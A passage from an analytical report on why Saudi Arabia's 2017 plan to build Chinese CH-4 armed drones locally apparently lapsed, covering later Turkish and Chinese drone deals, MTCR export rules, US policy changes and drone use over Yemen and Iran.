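In 2019, two years after signing with CASC, KACST announced a deal to produce the TB001, a larger armed drone from another Chinese company, Tengden. The deal covered a three-engined version called Al-Eqab-1 and a twin-engined one called Al-Eqab-2. Mitzer and Oliemans found in 2022 that the work had taken so long that it was uncertain whether the Saudi air force still wanted the aircraft.

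A Turkish design made more progress. The Saudi company Intra Defense Technologies adopted the Karayel-SU, an armed drone smaller than the CH-4, and renamed it the Haboob. Al Jundi's *Intra Saudi company starts making HABOOB UAV* reported a plan for six aircraft in 2021 and 40 within five years. AIN's *Saudi Arabia's Intra Pushes Ahead with Drone Programs* (2022) called the Haboob a licence-built Karayel.

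Sources give different dates for the start of Haboob production. The Stimson Center puts it in 2020. Mitzer and Oliemans wrote that the pandemic had delayed it by a year and a half and that it would begin in mid-2022. Their account is more convincing because it explains the delay, and the earlier date may reflect only an announced start. In September 2022 they listed the Haboob as in production, and Army Recognition saw a co-produced Karayel on display in February 2026.

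Intra also opened a factory in Riyadh in February 2024. Saudi Gazette's *INTRA Defense Technologies inaugurates drone factory in Riyadh* (2024) reports that GAMI licensed the factory, that it can make up to 120 aircraft a year, and that it started with Intra's own ASEF series. The ASEF-I is a small vertical-takeoff drone, so the figure does not mean the factory can make 120 aircraft the size of the CH-4. The kingdom publicised this factory's owner, product and capacity, but it never did the same for a CH-4 factory.

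The largest confirmed project is also Turkish. In July 2023 the kingdom agreed to buy the Akinci, a 4.5-tonne armed drone made by Baykar. Binnie reports in *Local production agreements signed for Saudi Bayraktar Akinci UAVs* that the state-owned Saudi Arabian Military Industries (SAMI) said up to 70 percent of the aircraft would be produced locally. In Breaking Defense's *SAMI exec on Saudi Arabian localization push, Turkish deal prospects* (2023), SAMI's chief executive, Walid Abukhaled, said Baykar would deliver an initial number from Turkey. SAMI would then make the airframes, install the wiring and complete the rest in its own facilities from about the beginning of 2026.

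It is unclear whether SAMI met that date. Binnie's *First Saudis complete Akinci training* reports that aircraft at a graduation ceremony in Turkey almost certainly carried Saudi serial numbers, but no deliveries had been confirmed. Even before any confirmed delivery, the Akinci project had produced more public evidence than the CH-4 plan: a stated local share, a list of tasks, a target date and photographs of aircraft.

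Chinese firms stayed active in the kingdom. The March 2022 agreement between China Electronics Technology Group and ACES was part of a joint venture called Aerial Solutions. Helou reports that it would include a research centre and work on cameras, radars, flight controls and small electric drones that take off vertically. The plan did not include CH-4 production.

Late in 2022, Chinese media reported that Saudi Arabia had bought $4 billion worth of weapons after the Zhuhai air show, including as many as 300 CH-4s. The South China Morning Post noted that neither government had confirmed the deal. The figure of 300 is suspect because it had circulated in 2017 for a different aircraft. The reported package also included a production line, but it was for the TB001, not the CH-4.

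The next Chinese aircraft with firmer evidence behind it was the Wing Loong-10B, a jet-powered drone that flies higher than the CH-4. According to Parakala's *WDS 2024*, a Chinese company official told Janes at the Riyadh show in February 2024 that the drone would soon enter service with the Saudi air force. The report does not mention local production.

In March 2026, reports described a similar agreement, worth $5 billion, between AVIC and GAMI for a line in Jeddah that would make about 48 Wing Loong-3s a year. The Wing Loong-3 weighs about 6,200 kg at take-off, nearly five times as much as the CH-4. Defence Security Asia discussed the agreement's strategic consequences at length but acknowledged that neither government had confirmed it. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) found that it was still unconfirmed in June. These reports give more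 detail than the CH-4 announcement did, but they are less authoritative because KACST announced the CH-4 agreement itself.

A US-Saudi venture has begun building a plant near Riyadh for a different kind of drone. Martin (2026) reports in *US-Saudi venture to build Shahed drone clones in Riyadh* that the plant will make the SkyWasp, which flies up to 1,500 km and destroys itself on its target. A founder of the venture declined to say when production would begin. Because the SkyWasp does not return to base, it would not replace the CH-4. It reflects a need for cheap long-range weapons that became urgent when Iran attacked the Gulf states in 2026.

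These later projects suggest that the CH-4 plan lapsed. KACST's agreement on the TB001 is the strongest evidence, because the same institution still wanted to produce a Chinese armed drone locally but chose another manufacturer. The Turkish projects are weaker evidence. Mitzer and Oliemans suggest that the poor service record of Chinese drones may have pushed the kingdom towards Turkey, but they date its interest in Turkish aircraft to at least 2017, about when it signed with CASC. Its later purchases from Turkey therefore need not mean that the Chinese plan had failed.

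Saudi Arabia founded SAMI in 2017 to build up its arms industry, and SAMI later took on the Akinci work. The CH-4 production plan belonged to a research body and may also have lost its sponsor as a result. No source documents a decision to drop the plan, and neither party has announced a cancellation. A small shop that repairs CH-4s, or once assembled a few from kits, could exist unnoticed, but a factory making them in quantity for years would be much harder to miss.

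## What the agreement meant for the spread of armed drones

Analysts disagreed about how a Saudi drone factory would affect the region. Ian Armstrong, writing in The Diplomat in April 2017, expected it to spread armed drones among the kingdom's neighbours and make wars more likely. RUSI doubted that the Saudi air force had much use for the drones it already owned. No evidence of a working CH-4 factory has emerged, so nobody can test these forecasts directly. But nine years of arms sales and wars show whether the pressures they assumed were real.

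### Two forecasts

Armstrong argues that Chinese drones were already far cheaper than American ones, and that a factory in the kingdom would also give nearby states easy access to repairs, parts and weapons. Those states would want armed drones of their own to balance Saudi Arabia's growing fleet. Even 30 Wing Loong IIs, the lower of the two reported figures for that order, would equal about a third of the US Air Force's 93 MQ-9 Reapers, the closest American equivalent.

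Armstrong argued that governments would then use force more readily because they no longer had to risk pilots. In Syria, for example, Saudi Arabia had given modest support to US-led airstrikes with piloted aircraft, and might now bomb more often with drones. Such strikes could grow into wars with many casualties. Armstrong accepted that drones would also help governments fight armed groups and protect infrastructure, but thought the danger of escalation outweighed these benefits.

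The point about repairs and parts matters most for the 2017 agreement because it depends on a factory in the region. The rest of the argument would apply equally to a large purchase of finished drones.

RUSI was more sceptical. It noted that the Saudi air force already had hundreds of modern F-15 and Typhoon jets, and concluded that the kingdom had acquired armed drones mainly for prestige and to build up its defence industry. Drones were scattered among regional commanders in the air force and the army, perhaps according to each commander's connections. RUSI found little evidence that Saudi Arabia regularly flew its Wing Loongs over Yemen.

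Chinese drones also could not exchange data with the kingdom's Western-supplied command network, its jets or its airborne radar aircraft. Planners at the air operations centre would therefore have found it hard to combine a CH-4's video with other intelligence, or to coordinate its strikes with those of the jets.

RUSI expected this to change if Saudi Arabia produced as many as 300 armed drones, because they would lose their prestige and become routine equipment, and commanders would feel pressure to use them with so many available. Armstrong agrees, so the two disagree mostly about the effects of a small fleet. But mass production would not have solved the network problem unless Saudi engineers also gained design authority over the drones' software.

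### The export rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 states that want to limit the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Category I, which has the strictest controls, includes complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), the founders considered 500 kg the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km the shortest distance for a strategic strike.

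Drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload fall into Category II, and governments have more freedom to export them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The four Chinese drones below can all fly much farther than 300 km, so their category depends on their payload.

| Aircraft | Published payload | Category | Building a factory for it abroad |
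|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4B | 345 kg | II | Case-by-case review |
| Wing Loong II | 480 kg | II | Case-by-case review |
| CH-5 | About 1,000 kg | I | Not allowed |
| Wing Loong-3 | 2,300 kg | I | Not allowed |

The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I drones, though governments may make rare exceptions. The guidelines allow no exceptions for facilities to produce these drones. The CH-4 falls outside Category I, so a Saudi factory for it would have been compatible with the guidelines, provided that Beijing reviewed the transfer of production technology as strictly as a transfer of the aircraft. Page and Sonne's report that the March 2017 agreement included the CH-5 matters because that drone is in Category I, and the guidelines would have prohibited a factory for it. The guidelines would also prohibit the reported Wing Loong-3 production line in Jeddah.

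The guidelines also cover re-export. Before exporting an item that could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, a government should obtain assurances that the recipient will not modify or copy it, or pass on the original, a copy or a derivative, without that government's consent. Under these terms, Saudi Arabia could have marketed its CH-4s to neighbours, as al-Ghamdi proposed, but Beijing could have blocked any sale.

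China is not a member of the regime, but it agreed in 1992 to adhere to the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Arms Control Association reports a similar pledge in 2004. Its best-known commitment is narrower and does not cover drones. On 21 November 2000, China formally promised not to export ballistic missile components and technology that the regime restricts, according to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000). The Arms Control Association reports that in August 2002 China also published a list of missile-related and dual-use goods that need government approval for export.

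China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. That October, members meeting in Seoul decided against admitting it because they doubted its proliferation record, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists the application as still under review. Membership would have had limited effect, since the regime has no penalties and no member can veto another's exports. In practice, the only check on a Saudi factory was China's willingness to follow the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports already name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

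### American refusals and the later loosening

The payload limit gave China a commercial advantage. The American Predator and Reaper fall into Category I, so under the guidelines, the US had to treat each sale as a rare exception, while China could sell the CH-4 without breaking the same rules.

Two of Saudi Arabia's neighbours bought Chinese drones after failing to buy American ones. Iraq bought at least four CH-4s in 2015 when it could not complete a deal for Predators, and the United Arab Emirates bought two models of Wing Loong, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. In the Saudi case, Armstrong gave equal weight to the Obama administration's human rights conditions and to price. CBS News' *China drives use of armed drones in Middle East, report finds* also attributes China's sales to low prices and a lack of political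 conditions.

The United States responded by loosening its rules in stages. In 2017 it began proposing that MTCR members relax controls on some drones, and in April 2018 the Trump administration replaced Obama's 2015 export policy. In July 2020, without waiting for the other MTCR members to agree, the administration decided to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of refusal for the Reaper and similar aircraft. The Biden administration kept this policy.

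The change produced few American sales. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. The UAE had been waiting since 2020 to buy up to 18 MQ-9s when Washington approved eight for Qatar in March 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *US gives initial approval for Qatar to purchase MQ-9 armed drones*. If completed, the Qatari sale would be the first of the MQ-9B to the Middle East, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The MTCR was therefore only one of the obstacles to American sales.

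On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighters. A US official told Reuters that the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Competition from Chinese exports thus helped bring about a change that could put many more American drones into the region. The Saudi factory plan was at most a small part of that competition, and no source shows that it influenced the decision.

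Saudi Arabia was the most immediate potential beneficiary. Reuters (2025) reported that the new policy would allow a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s, which the kingdom had requested that spring. In May 2025 the manufacturer, General Atomics, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the proposed package could include as many as 200 aircraft. By November, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*, the talks covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, which are uncrewed combat aircraft designed to work with piloted jets.

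By early December 2026 there was no public record of a signed Saudi order for MQ-9s or of US approval for one. The State Department did approve other major sales to the kingdom that September, including a proposed $24 billion deal for stealth fighters (Altman, 2026, *F-35 Sale To Saudi Arabia Approved By State Department*) and one for guided bombs and tank engines (Singsit, 2026, *US approves $5.75bn JDAM-ER, tank engine sales to Saudi Arabia*). The drone sale may just be taking longer, since the US was still loosening its export rules. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 13 August 2026 further eased controls on drones and their components, according to the law firm Steptoe.

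If the sale goes through, Saudi Arabia will get far more armed drones than the five CH-4s SIPRI recorded. The new drones should also be easier to connect to the kingdom's Western command network, which would remove the main technical obstacle RUSI identified.

### Where the region's drones came from

China spread armed drones through the Middle East mainly by exporting finished aircraft. According to SIPRI data summarised by CSIS, China delivered 163 strike-capable drones abroad between 2008 and 2018. The UAE bought the largest share of Chinese drones in that period, 22.1 percent, followed by Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan. These totals do not separate licensed production from direct exports, but the Saudi aircraft were almost certainly direct exports.

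Alden and colleagues give a Saudi total of 70 drones, about twice the number that the CSIS percentages imply. The difference probably reflects orders that China had not yet filled. Only five of the 70 were CH-4s.

The timing also suggests that the Saudi agreement did not set off a regional race. Egypt, Iraq and Jordan already had CH-4s when KACST and CASC signed, and the UAE had Wing Loongs. According to CNAS, Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021. CNAS counts transactions rather than aircraft, so one large order such as the Saudi Wing Loong II purchase has little effect on its trend. Even so, the figures show that many states easily acquired armed drones without a factory in the region. A study reported by DroneXL (2020) found that 11 of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought them from China.

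China's arms trade has since moved away from the Middle East. In *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) report that 77 percent of Chinese arms exports in 2021–25 went to Asia and Oceania and 13 percent to Africa. Serbia took 6.8 percent, which leaves about 3 percent for the Middle East, the Americas and the rest of Europe. These figures cover all major arms, so drone exports could have followed a different pattern. Saudi Arabia got 77 percent of its arms imports from the United States, and China was not among its three largest suppliers.

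There is no documented case of Saudi Arabia re-exporting a Chinese drone. The kingdom is not among SIPRI's 25 largest arms exporters, though transferring a few aircraft would not put it there. The clearest example of a Gulf state using Chinese drones in another country's war involves the UAE. It has deployed Wing Loongs in Sudan to support the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, according to a New York Times report cited in Middle East Eye's *Chinese drone downed in Iran*. Those aircraft were imported, so the kind of harm Armstrong feared did not require local production.

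### The CH-4 in service

Iraq provides the best test of Armstrong's argument about repairs. Its air force reported that its CH-4s had carried out more than 260 strikes against Islamic State by the second half of 2018, according to the South China Morning Post. Al-Monitor writes that a 2019 US inspector general's report found that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's ten CH-4s able to fly missions.

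The state of Iraq's fleet supports Armstrong's view that a repair centre would have mattered. A working plant in neighbouring Saudi Arabia could have supplied parts and mechanics and returned several aircraft to combat. But Iraq's record suggests that no such centre was serving the country two years after the agreement, either because nobody had built one or because Baghdad did not use it. The record also shows that counting deliveries exaggerates the number of drones a country can use. Seth Frantzman, who has written a book on drone warfare, told Al-Monitor that large Chinese drones have often disappointed buyers because desert conditions are so hard on them.

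The CH-4 also faced ground fire over Yemen. RUSI suspected that a shoulder-fired missile had hit the CH-4 that crashed there in August 2018. It also reported that Iran was strengthening the air defences of the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. The reported loss of more than twelve Saudi CH-4s by July 2022 suggests that Saudi Arabia was using them more than RUSI had believed in 2018, although some of the wrecks may have been Emirati.

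Fighting between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis escalated again in July 2026. In one week the Houthis claimed to have shot down two Turkish-made Saudi drones, an Akinci and a Karayel (Xinhua, *Houthi group says it shot down Saudi-operated drone*, 2026). They also claimed to have shot down a CH-4 in October (RT, *Хуситы заявили, что сбили саудовский БПЛА CH-4 в небе над Йеменом*, 2026), a Wing Loong II later that month (Press TV, *Yemeni Armed Forces intercept, shoot down armed Saudi spy drone over Ta’izz*, 2026) and another in November (Press TV, *Yemeni Armed Forces detect, down armed Saudi surveillance drone over Lahij*, 2026).

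State media relayed all of these claims from the Houthis, who are a party to the war and have an obvious interest in exaggerating. If the claims are even partly right, Saudi Arabia now flies armed drones routinely, which RUSI expected only after mass production. Imports from China and Turkey seem to have been enough for routine use.

Piloted jets were still central to the campaign. In September 2026 the Houthis accused Saudi Arabia of more than 450 airstrikes in a week and reported two formations of F-15s over western Yemen, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim downing Saudi armed reconnaissance drone in Yemen's Marib* (2026). They also claimed to have shot down an F-15. Saudi leaders were evidently willing to risk pilots, so this war is weak evidence that drones lowered their threshold for using force. The July escalation began when the Houthis banned Saudi-linked shipping from the Red Sea.

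### The Iran war and the drone over Shiraz

Chinese drones also appeared in the war that began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli attacks on Iran. In early April Iran displayed the wreckage of a drone it had shot down near the southern city of Shiraz. Iran's Tasnim news agency called it an American MQ-9, but open-source analysts identified it as a Wing Loong II. Middle East Eye could not independently confirm this. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both fly the Wing Loong II, while the United States, Israel and Iran are not known to fly it.

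Nobody has established which country operated the drone. Both Gulf states had a motive, since Iran had attacked them. US officials later said that each had secretly struck Iran in retaliation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Saudi Arabia and UAE carried out secret attacks in Iran* (2026). SOFX, citing Reuters, dates the Saudi strikes to late March, days before the wreckage appeared.

Other evidence points towards the UAE. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iran told the United Nations that Emirati drones had bombed Qeshm island on 1 April. Those drones were Turkish Akincis, however. Air Data News relays a Guardian report of images that appeared to show Wing Loongs and French-built Mirage jets inside Iran, and the UAE flies both. This makes the UAE somewhat more likely but does not rule out Saudi Arabia.

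The Shiraz incident has no known connection to the 2017 agreement, since the Wing Loong II is not a CASC aircraft. It does show that a Gulf state was prepared to send an armed Chinese drone deep into Iran, which is close to the escalation Armstrong predicted. But the reported Gulf strikes were retaliation for Iranian attacks, and the Saudi air force and Emirati Mirages also seem to have taken part. Drones may have made some missions easier to hide or deny without being the reason either country joined the fighting.

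The war has increased Gulf demand for military equipment, though much of it is for defence against drones and missiles. In *Iran conflict could open door for new players in Gulf defense market*, Jovovic expects Gulf states to buy interceptors, cheaper counter-drone weapons and airborne radar. The CH-4 is built to watch and strike ground targets, so it meets few of these needs. Jovovic also expects China to seek a larger market share and Gulf governments to insist on more local production.

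Al-Monitor similarly sees an opportunity for Chinese firms, which can deliver quickly and impose fewer restrictions on use, but describes their equipment as a supplement to Western systems. China also faces new competition from Ukraine, which now makes drones and counter-drone systems on a large scale and signed cooperation agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in 2026.
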